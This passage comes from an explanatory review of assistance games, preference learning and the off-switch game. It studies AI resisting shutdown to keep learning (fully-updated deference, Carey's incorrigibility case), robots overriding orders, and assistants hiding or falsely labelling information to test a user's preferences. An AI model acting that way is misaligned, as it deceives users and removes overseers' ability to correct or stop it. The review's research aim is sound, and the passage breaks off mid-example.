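The researchers then tested how much listeners with different assumptions could learn from these messages. A listener that took the messages literally earned 0.79 points per future choice. Pragmatic listeners that assumed the same horizon for every guide earned 0.83 and 0.91, and one that was told the true horizon earned 0.93. A listener that inferred the horizon and the rewards together did best, with 0.94. This listener draws narrow conclusions from an instruction, which suggests that the guide is thinking only of this patch, and generalizes further from a description, which suggests a longer horizon.

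These results seem to contradict Milli and Dragan, but the two papers mean different things by "literal". The literal listener carries out an instruction and learns nothing about mushrooms from it. Milli and Dragan's literal robot learns what the person wants, while assuming that she is not teaching. It is more like the pragmatic listener that assumes H is 1, which takes an instruction to reflect only what the guide prefers at this patch. Sumers and colleagues agree that assuming the wrong horizon is risky, and their best listener does not assume a particular one.

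For the woman in the corridor, "take route B" is an instruction, while "the floor is wet" and "I don't like you near my desk" would both be descriptions, the first of the world and the second of a preference. The mushroom model does not distinguish between these two kinds of description. A guide may give spotted mushrooms a high value because they are nourishing or just because the guide likes the taste. The model stores the same number in both cases, although a tourist with different tastes should rely on it only in the first.

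### Teaching a fact or teaching a goal

People use actions to teach facts as well as goals. In a second experiment in *Communication in Action*, 80 people crossed a grid with tiles that could make them jump two squares instead of one. Depending on their strength, the tiles worked either three times out of four or one time out of four. Participants showing a partner the tiles' strength jumped more often. They also took more risky jumps over squares that carried a penalty, since the risk makes sense only to someone who expects the jump to work. Observers of these demonstrations had more than twice the odds of judging the tiles correctly.

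The paper also applies its model to a 2012 study by Butler and Markman, in which an experimenter who was tidying up placed a wooden block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. Four-year-olds tried harder to pick up paperclips with other blocks if the experimenter had said "Look, watch this" than if the experimenter had placed the block on purpose without comment, or apparently by accident. Putting the block on the paperclips didn't help with tidying, so a literal reader would treat it as noise, but a pragmatic reader takes it as a deliberate sign that such blocks are magnetic.

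The model behind this work can infer facts and goals at the same time:

b′(W, G, B | D) ∝ P(D | W, G, B) × b(W, G, B).

Here D is the demonstration, W is how the world works, G is what the demonstrator wants, B is what she wants the observer to believe, and b and b′ are the observer's beliefs before and after the demonstration. Observers in the tile experiments always knew whether they were supposed to learn about points or about jumps, but the robot in the corridor isn't told whether her push is about the floor or the desk.

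To work that out, a pragmatic robot has to consider what she thinks it doesn't know, because she has no reason to teach it something she thinks it already knows. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) shows how easily a teacher's beliefs about what the robot knows can go out of date. One member of a family teaches a household robot where to put the cutlery, and another later teaches it where the mug goes. The first then returns and, unaware of that lesson, teaches the mug's place again. A robot that treats every lesson as a correction would wrongly conclude that it had misunderstood where the mug goes.

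None of these studies tests what happens when a reader mistakes a fact for a goal, so the following example is an inference from their models. Suppose the woman stops the robot, turns it firmly towards route B and holds it there for a moment. Only someone who means to teach would do this, so a pragmatic robot can rule out a slip. Assume that a wet floor and a dislike were equally likely beforehand, and ignore the small chance that both are true. The robot is 95% sure that she knows it can't tell what people like, but it thinks there is only a 5% chance that she believes it can't see the floor. It therefore gives a dislike a probability of 0.95 and a wet floor 0.05.

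In fact there is a puddle, and she gave the warning because she had noticed dirt on the robot's camera. A literal robot with the earlier figures treats this as an ordinary push and assigns a probability of 0.35 each to the wet floor and the dislike. It is unsure, but it gives the wet floor, the correct explanation, seven times the probability that the pragmatic robot does.

The pragmatic robot's mistake also lasts longer. Suppose the next morning she sends the robot along route A, past her desk. The literal robot lowers its estimated chance of a dislike to 0.01 and goes back to the short route. The pragmatic robot lowers its estimate only to 0.28, which is still above the one-in-six threshold for avoiding A, so it keeps making the detour. She has to send it past her desk a second time before it returns to the short route.

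The robot can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If she dislikes having it near her, but it assumes that emphatic pushes are about hazards, it lowers its estimate of the chance that she dislikes its presence to 0.05 and returns to her desk the next morning, whereas the literal robot would have stayed away.

A pragmatic robot that guesses her topic correctly does better than the literal one in both cases. If it doesn't know what she thinks it lacks, it can still use the emphasis to rule out a slip, which leaves a wet floor and a dislike with a probability of 0.5 each.

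Telling the robot about the puddle in words would often be clearer, but words depend more on a shared view of the scene. If the robot can't see the plant, "Mind the wet patch by the plant" is little help, but a person can still guide it away by the arm. *Show or Tell?* (2020) tested this in a teaching game in which teacher and learner sometimes perceived different things. The mismatch hurt teaching through language more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey fine distinctions.

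The robot can also correct her idea of what it knows. In Mirenzi and Admoni's method, the learner shows the teacher a pair of examples in order of preference, chosen to reveal something the teacher doesn't realize it has learned. They tested this with 101 people who took turns with a simulated second teacher. The learner's final estimate of the preferences was better with these tailored messages than with no messages or with a plain summary of what it believed. In the participants' own turns, the tailored messages did better than no messages but not better than the summary.

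The messages in that study covered only preferences. In the corridor, the robot would also have to show her what it believes about the floor. If she could see that it thinks the floor is dry, she would know it needed a warning, and the robot would have better grounds for reading her next push as a warning.

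## Asking questions and arranging tests to tell the two apart

After the push in the corridor, the robot assigned a probability of 0.35 each to a wet floor and a dislike. So far it has relied on whatever evidence came later to tell them apart. It can also seek evidence by asking her a question or by arranging a choice in which the two reasons would lead her to act differently.

### What a question is worth

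A question is worth asking only if some answer would change a later choice. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the value of a question q as

value(q) = Σ P(y | q) × V(b_y) − V(b).

Here b is the machine's current belief, V(b) is the expected value of the best action under that belief, y is a possible answer, and b_y is the belief after hearing that answer. The machine asks a question if the value of asking outweighs the person's time and effort. In tests with language models, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

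The table shows the formula applied to three questions the robot could ask after the push, assuming she answers truthfully and takes the first question to be about the floor.

| Question | Value on this trip | Value the next morning |
|---|---|---|
| "Is something wrong with that route?" | 0 | 0.14 |
| "Do you prefer the other route?" | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| "Do you mind me passing your desk?" | 0 | 0.66 |

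"Do you prefer the other route?" is the most useful question for this trip, because a "no" means that her push was a slip and the robot can go back to route A and gain 2. She answers "no" 34% of the time. But she would say "yes" whether the floor was wet or she disliked having the robot near her, so a "yes" leaves the two reasons at 0.53 and 0.52, as hard to separate as before.

"Is something wrong with that route?" separates the two, as a look at the floor would. The answer leaves open what is wrong and how long it will last. Her answer also depends on how she understands the question. If she counts her own annoyance as something wrong with the route, the robot learns no more from her "yes" than it would from a "yes" to the other question. Asking "Is the floor wet?" would be safer.

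On this trip, neither answer alone would change what the robot does. If she says only that the floor is dry, the chance that she dislikes the robot is still high enough to keep it on B. If she says only that she doesn't mind the robot, the chance that the floor is wet is still high enough to keep it there. Two reassuring answers together would send it back to A, so asking both questions is worth 0.68. A robot that considers one question at a time would ask neither, because each alone is worth nothing.

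Suppose that on the same morning a second robot, which has heard about the push, is about to carry coffee along A for a colleague who doesn't mind robots. Knowing whether the floor is wet is worth 1.3 to this robot, which is more than it is worth to the first.

### Why reducing uncertainty is not enough

A common alternative is to ask the question expected to reduce uncertainty most. The three questions in the corridor are nearly tied under that rule, since each is expected to yield between 0.92 and 0.94 bits of information about the floor and her preference. The questions differ in value because the robot can use some answers and not others.

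*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules on ambiguous requests for information. With a small language model, the method based on value reached its best correctness score, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. The version that chose questions to reduce uncertainty asked as many as nine and never scored above 0.54. The gain in correctness is small, so the main benefit is that the user has fewer questions to answer.

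The researchers also tested household cooking tasks in which a user had unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Their method satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences when it had examples from other users. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. The users in both tests were simulated, so the results provide little evidence of how much real people mind being asked.

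Sometimes it is better not to ask. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, the value-based method asked fewer questions, relied on corrections instead, and was correct about as often. This works because the assistant in that game sees the state of the world, so a correction can only be about what the user wants. In the corridor, a correction is another push that has the same two possible explanations as the first, and it may come after the robot has reached the water.

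### Asking the person or checking the world

A robot can apply the same reasoning to facts the person knows. In *GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024), a household robot can ask the person where an object is or tell them something it has seen. It values a request by how much the answer would change its plan, minus a fixed penalty for speaking. In simulated household tasks, the person and robot together finished 55.8% faster than the person alone. In a test with 12 people, the robot again gave the greatest speedup of the assistants compared.

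The measure only approximates the value of a question, because switching between two equally good routes could change the plan as much as switching to avoid a puddle. The robot both volunteered and requested facts, and the tests did not separate the benefits of the two. They did show a drawback of talking too much, since participants stopped paying attention to another assistant that kept mentioning irrelevant objects.

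Because the person may be wrong, *Knowing When to Yield* has the machine choose between querying the world to test a fact and querying the speaker to test what they believe about it. Suppose the woman was remembering a puddle that is no longer there. If the robot only looks at the floor and finds it dry, it will think a dislike more likely. If it also asks her, and she says the floor is wet, her false belief explains the push and the probability of a dislike falls back to 0.10.

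The person may also find it easier to show an answer than to state one. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm names the feature it is unsure about, such as closeness to a laptop, before it requests demonstrations. This helps the person demonstrate the right thing, provided the robot is right that it is missing the person's preference and not a fact about the world.

### Choices that reveal a goal

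A robot can sometimes learn what it needs without asking, by bringing about a situation in which different goals call for different actions. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call these situations critical decision points. They score a state s, after a history of actions H, by

M(s, H) = Σ D(p_i, p_j),

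where the sum runs over every pair of possible goals. Here p_i gives the probability of each next action by a person with goal i, and D measures how much two such sets of probabilities differ. If everyone would do the same thing in a state whatever their goal, M is zero and watching them there reveals nothing.

In their first task, a person and a robot take turns cooking one of 30 recipes, and only the person knows which. A stew and a salad share several ingredients, so the robot first helps to fetch those and leaves the pan and the bowl alone. The person then has to put the kale in one or the other, which reveals the dish. At each turn the robot looks up to four actions ahead and favours actions that would be useful for many recipes and would lead the person to make a revealing choice.

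A recipe took 18.7 steps on average if nobody did anything unnecessary. With simulated people, the pairs in each condition took the following number of extra steps:

| How the robot chose its actions | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Steering towards decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Maximizing information gain | 7.02 |
| Steering towards decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
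| Updating its belief and helping with the likeliest recipe | 11.0 |

The robot that maximized information gain did worse because it often committed too early. In a demonstration with a real robot arm, it fetched an onion while its partner was making a smoothie.

The second task is a game of hide-and-seek between two wheeled robots, one controlled by a human. The hider follows one of several secret routes and takes evasive action whenever it sees the seeker. The seeker therefore shows itself long enough to drive the hider towards a place where the possible routes divide, then moves out of view and watches which way the hider goes. In laboratory trials, this seeker caught the hider in 27 steps on average. A seeker that explored at random took 39 more steps, and one that only tried to get close took 24 more.

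These are good results for the planning method but weak evidence about people. The simulated cooks followed the same recipe structures that Ghose and colleagues used to train the robot's predictions, and one of the researchers played the person in the physical tests.

### What has to stay fixed

The robot in these tests knew every goal the person might have. It also assumed that the person kept the same goal throughout and made no mistakes, and in the cooking task both could see the whole kitchen. If the person could see something the robot couldn't, where she put the kale would be weaker evidence of her goal. Someone making a salad might put the kale in the pan for now because she had noticed that the bowl was cracked, and a robot that couldn't see the crack would conclude that she was making stew.

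For a choice to reveal a preference, the person and the robot must agree on every fact that could change which option is better. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) apply this idea of holding things fixed by keeping the robot's motion the same while a person rearranges objects. If the person moves one object, only that object can explain the change. But she may have moved a vase because she dislikes it there or because she knows the shelf is loose, so the method narrows down what she was responding to without showing whether she acted on a preference or on a fact she knew.

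The choice between routes A and B is a poor test for the corridor robot, because either reason makes her pick B almost every time. A better test would offer two other routes. Suppose route C passes her desk but avoids the suspect stretch of floor, while route D crosses that stretch but avoids her desk. Each is worth 10 when its own problem is absent, and the penalties are the same as before.

If the robot stops where C and D divide and lets her choose the way, a wet floor should make her choose C and a dislike should make her choose D. If she chooses C, the probability of a wet floor rises from 0.35 to 0.67 and that of a dislike falls to 0.07. If she chooses D, the probability of a dislike rises to 0.65 and that of a wet floor falls almost to zero. In each case, most of the remaining probability is that her first push was a slip. This test works without holding either unknown fixed because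 the two lead to different choices.

### When an assistant limits what a person observes

A machine can also arrange a test by changing what the person sees. Emmons and colleagues examine when an assistant that shares the person's goals would do this. They call an action observation-interfering if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if somebody could produce the second from the first, using random numbers if necessary, without knowing the true state. For example, a sharp photograph is more informative than a blurred copy, since anyone with the sharp one could blur it but nobody could recover the lost detail from the copy.

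An assistant may have three reasons to interfere. The first is to pass on something it knows. In one example, a person asks for a list of ten versions of CUDA, a software package, to see which are available. The assistant can't see which are available, but it knows which will work with her other software. It can tell her only by removing entries from the list. Its best policy is to hide every incompatible version, so that any version she picks from the list will work.

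Each removal takes information away from her, but the policy as a whole adds some, because if she knows the assistant's rule, the short list tells her which versions are both available and compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this broader sense, where she takes the rule into account. The assistant also doesn't need to remove entries if it has no private information, or if it can send her a message with everything it knows. Real messages take time to read, though, and people may misunderstand them.

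### Hiding a fact to learn a preference

The second reason is directly relevant to separating facts from preferences, because withholding a fact can make an otherwise uninformative choice reveal a preference. In the example, a person chooses one of two computers in a cluster for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether the CPU is made by AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference and will later have to choose between a GPU and a CPU machine for her.

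Suppose both computers on offer now are CPU machines, one of each brand. If the assistant describes them correctly, she picks her favourite brand, and it doesn't learn whether she prefers CPU or GPU machines, which matters for the later choice. If it falsely labels one as a GPU machine, her choice reveals that preference. Getting her favourite brand is worth 1 in the first choice, and getting the right type of machine is worth 10 in the second. If all her possible preferences are equally likely, the expected payoffs are as follows.

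| What happens | First choice | Later choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, and she picks her favourite brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| False label, and she picks by type | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Correct labels, and she uses her pick as a code for the type | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Correct labels, and she picks her favourite brand and states the type | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The third row shows a person who plays optimally in Emmons and colleagues' sense. She might signal "GPU" by picking the first computer and "CPU" by picking the second, whatever their brands. This removes the assistant's reason to interfere, but both sides must already understand the code. She also loses half a point on average by signalling this way, unlike in the block game. Emmons and colleagues consider such behaviour implausible and expect most people to simply pick the better machine.

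In the fourth row, she can say which type she wants, which is a simpler way to remove the reason for interference. The false label then has no advantage and still gives her the wrong brand half of the time. Letting only the assistant send messages doesn't help, because she has the missing information. If the assistant also has private information, messages have to go both ways to remove every reason for interference.

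The robot in the corridor example has a similar incentive to hide information. Suppose that some days later its camera shows a puddle on route A, and the woman chooses the route from a screen in another room. The robot still gives a dislike a probability of 0.35. If the screen shows the puddle, she will almost certainly choose B whatever her preference. If the screen hides it, she assumes the usual 10% chance of a wet floor, and her choice gives the robot evidence about her preference. The probability of a dislike rises to 0.66 if she chooses B and falls below 0.01 if she chooses A.

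But she chooses A about 48% of the time, and the coffee then goes into the water. If the robot follows her choice, hiding the puddle loses 3.9 on average that day. What it learns is worth about 0.47 on each later morning, so the test takes nine mornings to make up for that loss, even if the robot would otherwise have learned nothing more about her.

The robot could get much the same evidence by showing her the puddle and asking, "If the floor were dry, which way should I go?" The question has her assume a dry floor, but she can still use what she knows about the puddle when she makes the real choice. Her answer may not match what she would actually do, but no coffee is at risk when she gives it.

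### Making a choice easier

The third reason to interfere applies when the person makes mistakes. In the example, she chooses between two settings for a computer command. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual page shows which is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. Neither side has private information.

A perfect chooser would get 4 on average with either the manual or the summary. A person who follows the noisy-rational model with β at 1 gets 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. When she reads in the manual that the better setting is worth only 1, she picks the wrong one 27% of the time, because little seems to be at stake. With the summary, she always compares an expected 4 with 0, so she picks the wrong one less than 2% of the time.

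The summary's advantage depends on the model of error as well as the facts. If β is low enough, the manual is at least as good as any summary. As Rawat and Rust pointed out, the same formula describes a person who never errs but has reasons the observer can't see. If those reasons count towards what the choice is worth to her, the manual is better, at 4.16 against 4.02. An assistant that mistakes private knowledge for carelessness could therefore withhold details she would have used.

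### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues explored the drawbacks in a simulated game with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees the first quality of every product, and the assistant sees the second quality of some. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the person then chooses among the rest by the noisy-rational rule, using only the quality she can see. The assistant's best policy is to hide the products with the lowest second quality, treating any second quality it can't see as 0.5.

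The rules of the game determine the average payoff for two extreme kinds of person. The table assumes that the assistant sees the second quality of two products.

| Products hidden | Person chooses at random | Person always picks the best she can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If the person chooses at random, the assistant should hide four products, effectively making the choice itself, even though it knows less than she does. It should hide only one if she chooses well, because each further removal loses more of her information than it adds of the assistant's. Simulations of 30,000 games per setting showed the same pattern between these extremes. Hiding anything lowered the payoff when the assistant had no private information, and the more the assistant knew, the more products it should hide.

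The experiment covered an assistant's private information and a person's errors, but not tests of preference. It also did not involve real people, who might ask where the missing products had gone.

### When the person does not know the policy

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities. If the woman knows that the screen sometimes hides puddles, a dry picture makes her less certain but doesn't fool her. She doesn't need to know the exact policy, as long as she has a realistic idea of which policies are likely.

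A person who thinks the screen shows everything has no such protection. She may take the dry picture as proof that the floor is dry and send a colleague that way. Her choice can also mislead a second robot. If it sees her choose A and assumes that she has seen the floor, it will treat her choice as evidence that there is no puddle. But she chose A only because the first robot had hidden the puddle from her.

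## When the person knows more: the case for deferring

The robot can let the woman choose the route without working out why she prefers route B. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine that shares a person's goals has a reason to let that person decide.

Their game lasts one round. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U, which she knows and the robot doesn't. The robot has three options:

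- It can act at once, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. She then lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

### Why waiting is never worse

A person who knows U and makes no mistakes lets the robot act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth max(U, 0) in each case and E[max(U, 0)] on average. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, waiting is worth at least as much on average as acting at once, which is worth E[U], or switching off, which is worth 0.

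The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] ).

The first term is what the robot gives up on average by switching itself off when the action would have been good. The second is what it loses on average by going ahead when the action is bad. If U could be positive or negative, both terms are positive, so waiting is strictly better, even if the robot is 99% sure the action is good.

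Waiting helps only if her decision is linked to U. If the robot were switched off at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0.

### A person who makes mistakes

Suppose U is +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε. Acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 10(2p − 1). If the robot waits, it gains 10 when the action is good and she allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she allows it by mistake. Waiting is therefore worth

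10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε = 10(p − ε).

This is better than switching off when p is above ε, and better than acting when p is below 1 − ε. Waiting is best only when p lies between the two. With ε at 0.1, the values are:

| Chance that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 0 | 8.5 |

In the second row, she would stop an average of 4.5 bad actions in every hundred but also 9.5 good ones by mistake, so the robot does better by acting without her.

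Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off with a noisy-rational person and a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction),

where the slope is how fast the chance that she allows the action rises with U, and a correction is a decision against the robot's best guess. Waiting is worth more when the robot is unsure and her decisions track U closely. Their example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

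A designer could make the robot wait more often by making it less sure of itself. But in calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and artificial doubt did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Different errors and the price of asking

A single error rate doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers, regardless of the shape of its beliefs or the person's errors. These are the chance that the action is good, the average value of a good action, the average value of a bad one, the chance that the person decides correctly when the action is good, and the chance that she does so when it is bad.

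If p is 0.95 and she stops only 2% of good actions but lets 18% of bad ones through, waiting is worth 9.2, which is better than acting. If the two rates are swapped, waiting is worth only 7.8, which is worse. Her error rate, averaged over good and bad actions, is 10% either way, but the robot should wait only for a person who rarely stops good actions. The size of the possible loss also matters. If a bad action loses 100 instead of 10, and she again errs on 10% of good actions and 10% of bad ones, waiting is worth 8.05 and acting 4.5.

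Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that it is unrealistic for Wängberg and colleagues to describe an irrational person as someone who tries to minimize her own utility. With only two options, however, this is just another way to write an error probability. A stronger complaint is that the robot in that model never learns what she wants, which Benavoli and colleagues add. They prove that when the person's rationality is limited, the robot will remain under her supervision only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about her utility instead of relying on a single best guess.

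The original game also assumes that asking is free and happens only once. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, changed these assumptions one at a time. ("CIRL" is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games, and a "corrigible" machine is one that lets people correct it or switch it off.)

If asking lowers the payoff by c, waiting in the example is worth 10(p − ε) − c, and it is best only when p lies between ε + c/10 and 1 − ε − c/10. With ε at 0.1, raising c from 0 to 1 shrinks this range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.2–0.8, and the range disappears when c reaches 4. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks before it picks up each mug or rinses each plate. It would rarely do anything unwanted, but it would be too annoying to use.

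Repetition causes a different problem. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the person tells it to switch off. The robot concludes that the first action is bad, but the second might be good for the remaining 99 rounds, so it stays on and proposes that one next. Freedman and Gleave solve this by giving the person a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If the person says "off" instead, the robot can infer that nothing else it might propose is worth staying on for.

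People also make more mistakes when they judge long plans, so the robot could ask for approval one small step at a time. That means more questions, and small steps are not always easy to judge. One reader of the post gives the example of asking someone to approve single bits sent over an internet connection. Freedman and Gleave find some comfort in the fact that when their robots ignore an order to switch off, they usually pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to go ahead with the action the person has just rejected.

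### Unknown facts and unknown tastes

The proof that waiting is never worse doesn't depend on why the robot is unsure of U. It holds whether the action is bad because she dislikes it or because the floor is wet, as long as she knows it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present U as a matter of preference, but add in a footnote that a robot with perfect knowledge of her preferences could still need an off switch, because it might lack a fact that she has and choose something she knows to be disastrous.

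Benavoli and colleagues go further and let their robot learn the value of an action without having to separate the person's belief from her taste. In the standard theory, that value is a sum over possible states of the world, Σ p(s) × u(x(s)), where p is the person's belief, u is her taste and x(s) is what action x leads to in state s. In one of their examples, a shop assistant decides whether to refund a customer, and the best choice depends on whether the product is faulty and whether the customer is telling the truth.

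The distinction does matter when the robot has to decide whom to wait for. Take the corridor with the earlier figures, before anyone has pushed the robot. Let U be the value of route A minus the value of route B, so that taking B plays the part of switching off. U is 2 if the floor is dry and the woman has no dislike, −8 if only the floor is wet, −4 if only the dislike is present, and −14 if both are. If nobody makes mistakes and everybody wants what is best for her, the robot can expect the following:

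| Who chooses the route | Average gain over always taking B |
|---|---|
| The robot | 0.40 |
| The woman, from a room where she can't see the floor | 0.90 |
| A passer-by who sees the floor but doesn't know her tastes | 1.26 |
| The woman, with the floor in view | 1.62 |

With these numbers, it is better to ask a stranger standing in the corridor than to ask her while she is in another room. If wet floors were less common or her dislike were stronger, she could be the better person to ask. The full proof applies only to the last row, where one person knows everything that affects U.

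### When inference beats obedience

In the off-switch game, the robot always accepts the person's decision once it has asked. Milli and colleagues studied a longer game in which the person gives an order at every step and the robot decides each time whether to follow it. The robot sees the state of the world but doesn't know θ, the weights the person gives to the features of each action. They measured success by how much more reward the robot earns than it would by following every order.

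The best possible robot does at least as well as an obedient one, because following every order is one of the policies open to it. When the person makes mistakes, it does better by combining her orders to learn what she usually wants. As it learns, it follows only the orders that are best for her. The more mistakes she makes, the more it can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn. If she never makes mistakes, the best robot obeys every order.

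This reasoning holds only if the preference stays the same from one order to the next. Suppose p is 0.6 and ε is 0.1 in the earlier example, and the person says "go ahead" on Monday and "stop" on Tuesday. If U is a fixed taste, the two orders cancel out and the chance that the action is good returns to 0.6. Acting is then worth 2, so the robot should disobey her on Tuesday. But if U depends on a fact that changes independently every day, Monday's order is irrelevant. After Tuesday's "stop", the chance that the action is good is only 0.14, so the robot should obey.

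Mistaking a daily fact for a fixed taste is worse than the reverse. An obedient robot earns 5 a day on average whether U is a fixed taste or a daily fact. If U is a fixed taste, a robot that learns it will eventually earn close to 6, so treating the taste as a daily fact loses at most 1 a day. If U is a daily fact and the robot treats it as a taste, it will hear "go ahead" on 58% of days and eventually become certain that the action is always good. It will then ignore every warning and earn 2 a day instead of 5.

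### Missing features and the test on early orders

Milli and colleagues tested a similar mistake in simulations. Each run began with a random set of weights for 10 features. At every step, the robot had 10 possible actions with newly drawn features, and a simulated person gave a noisy-rational order with β at 0.5. The robot found the weights that made her orders so far most probable, then chose the best action under those weights.

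When the robot knew all the features, it earned more than an obedient one and approached the maximum gain. Extra features that the person didn't care about made it more obedient, but it still reached the same maximum. With features missing, it obeyed too little and could earn less than a robot that followed every order, because it tried to explain her orders with the features it had and overrode any orders that didn't fit. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

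A person can give a robot an order that it cannot explain. Suppose the robot can move at low, medium or high speed, and knows only that each step up in speed saves the same amount of time and adds the same amount of noise. Whatever weights the person gives to time and noise, medium speed is never strictly better than both of the others. If she orders medium speed because coffee spills at high speed and goes cold at low speed, no set of weights would account for her order.

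The test on early orders looks for this problem. It uses the fact that a robot that picks the most probable weights will follow her first order whenever some set of weights would make that order best. (The weights must be allowed to be large enough, though not infinitely large.) The test has three steps:

1. The robot obeys every order during a trial period.
2. For each of those orders, it checks whether it would have followed the order if that had been the only one it had ever received.
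3. If the answer is "yes" almost every time, it starts to act on its own estimate. Otherwise it goes on obeying.

With a trial period of ten orders, the tested robot earned more than the untested one when features were missing, and the same amount when none were missing. A robot that weighs her orders against prior beliefs can't use this test, because it may disobey a perfectly explicable first order. Another advantage of the simpler method is that its choices don't change if the robot is wrong about β, since a different β only multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number.

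The test can't detect a daily fact that the robot has mistaken for a taste. In the example with two options, "go ahead" and "stop" each make sense on their own, so the robot passes the test and later ignores the person's warnings. The test may also misjudge a beginner like those Abdel Sadek and colleagues study. If her clumsy first orders make no sense under any weights, the robot will conclude that its model is incomplete and keep obeying her.

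### Once the machine has learned

In the off-switch game, a robot that learns about a fixed taste soon has no reason to wait. With p at 0.6 and ε at 0.1, a single "go ahead" raises p to 0.93, already above the limit of 0.9. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection to using uncertainty to keep machines under control. The argument is closely associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

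In its example, an AI considers three possible goals and begins to pursue the first. When it sees its programmers move towards the shutdown button, it rules out the first goal and gives the other two even odds. Suppose full success at the right goal is worth 100, the wrong goal is worth nothing, and people would achieve 70 without the AI. Pursuing either remaining goal, or dividing its effort between them, has an expected value of 50. Shutting down is worth 70, so the AI seems to have a good reason to let people switch it off.

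But it may also be able to avoid shutdown, find out which goal is right, and then pursue that one, which is worth almost 100. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap. In their game, the person's decision is the only source of information about U, and a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

Making the AI believe that it can't learn any more about the goal removes its reason to defer. It defers because it believes that people know the right goal and act on it, which implies that it could learn the goal by watching them. If it believes that nothing people do could reveal the goal, it will average over the remaining possible goals and act as though that average were its fixed goal.

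Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes a short exchange about this between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. Russell replies that "keep observing" is itself an action, so the original result applies to it. Unless the AI is certain that people would allow it to go on observing, it does better to announce the plan and let them decide. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with it.

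Russell also argues that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal a probability of zero. A small error in the model might not matter much. If people got 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without the AI.

Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops learning when more evidence isn't worth the effort, which can happen long before it is certain. The AI can foresee this and will protect itself in advance. He also expects that any learning rule people now know how to write would settle on something far from human values.

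Russell is right that it does no harm for a machine to stop deferring if it has learned the truth. In the simple game, a robot that is 99% sure of a person's fixed taste serves her better by acting than by deferring to her when she makes mistakes 10% of the time. But this does little to reassure someone who wants an off switch in case the machine learned the wrong thing. So the disagreement is mostly about how wrong the machine's model might be, and neither side offers a calculation that would settle it.

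The argument is also mainly about preferences. New facts give the robot a new reason to defer, however well it knows the person. Suppose months of experience have lowered the chance that the woman dislikes having the robot near her to 1%, but the robot still can't see the floor. If she steers it onto B, the chance of a wet floor rises from 10% to 47%, and the robot should stay on B. This reason to defer would disappear only if the robot got a reliable view of the floor.

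### When the model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a simple game to show how a faulty model can defeat an off switch. A robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and can tell the robot what to do. But in 10% of robots, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus, so they value the risky option at 2 or 54.

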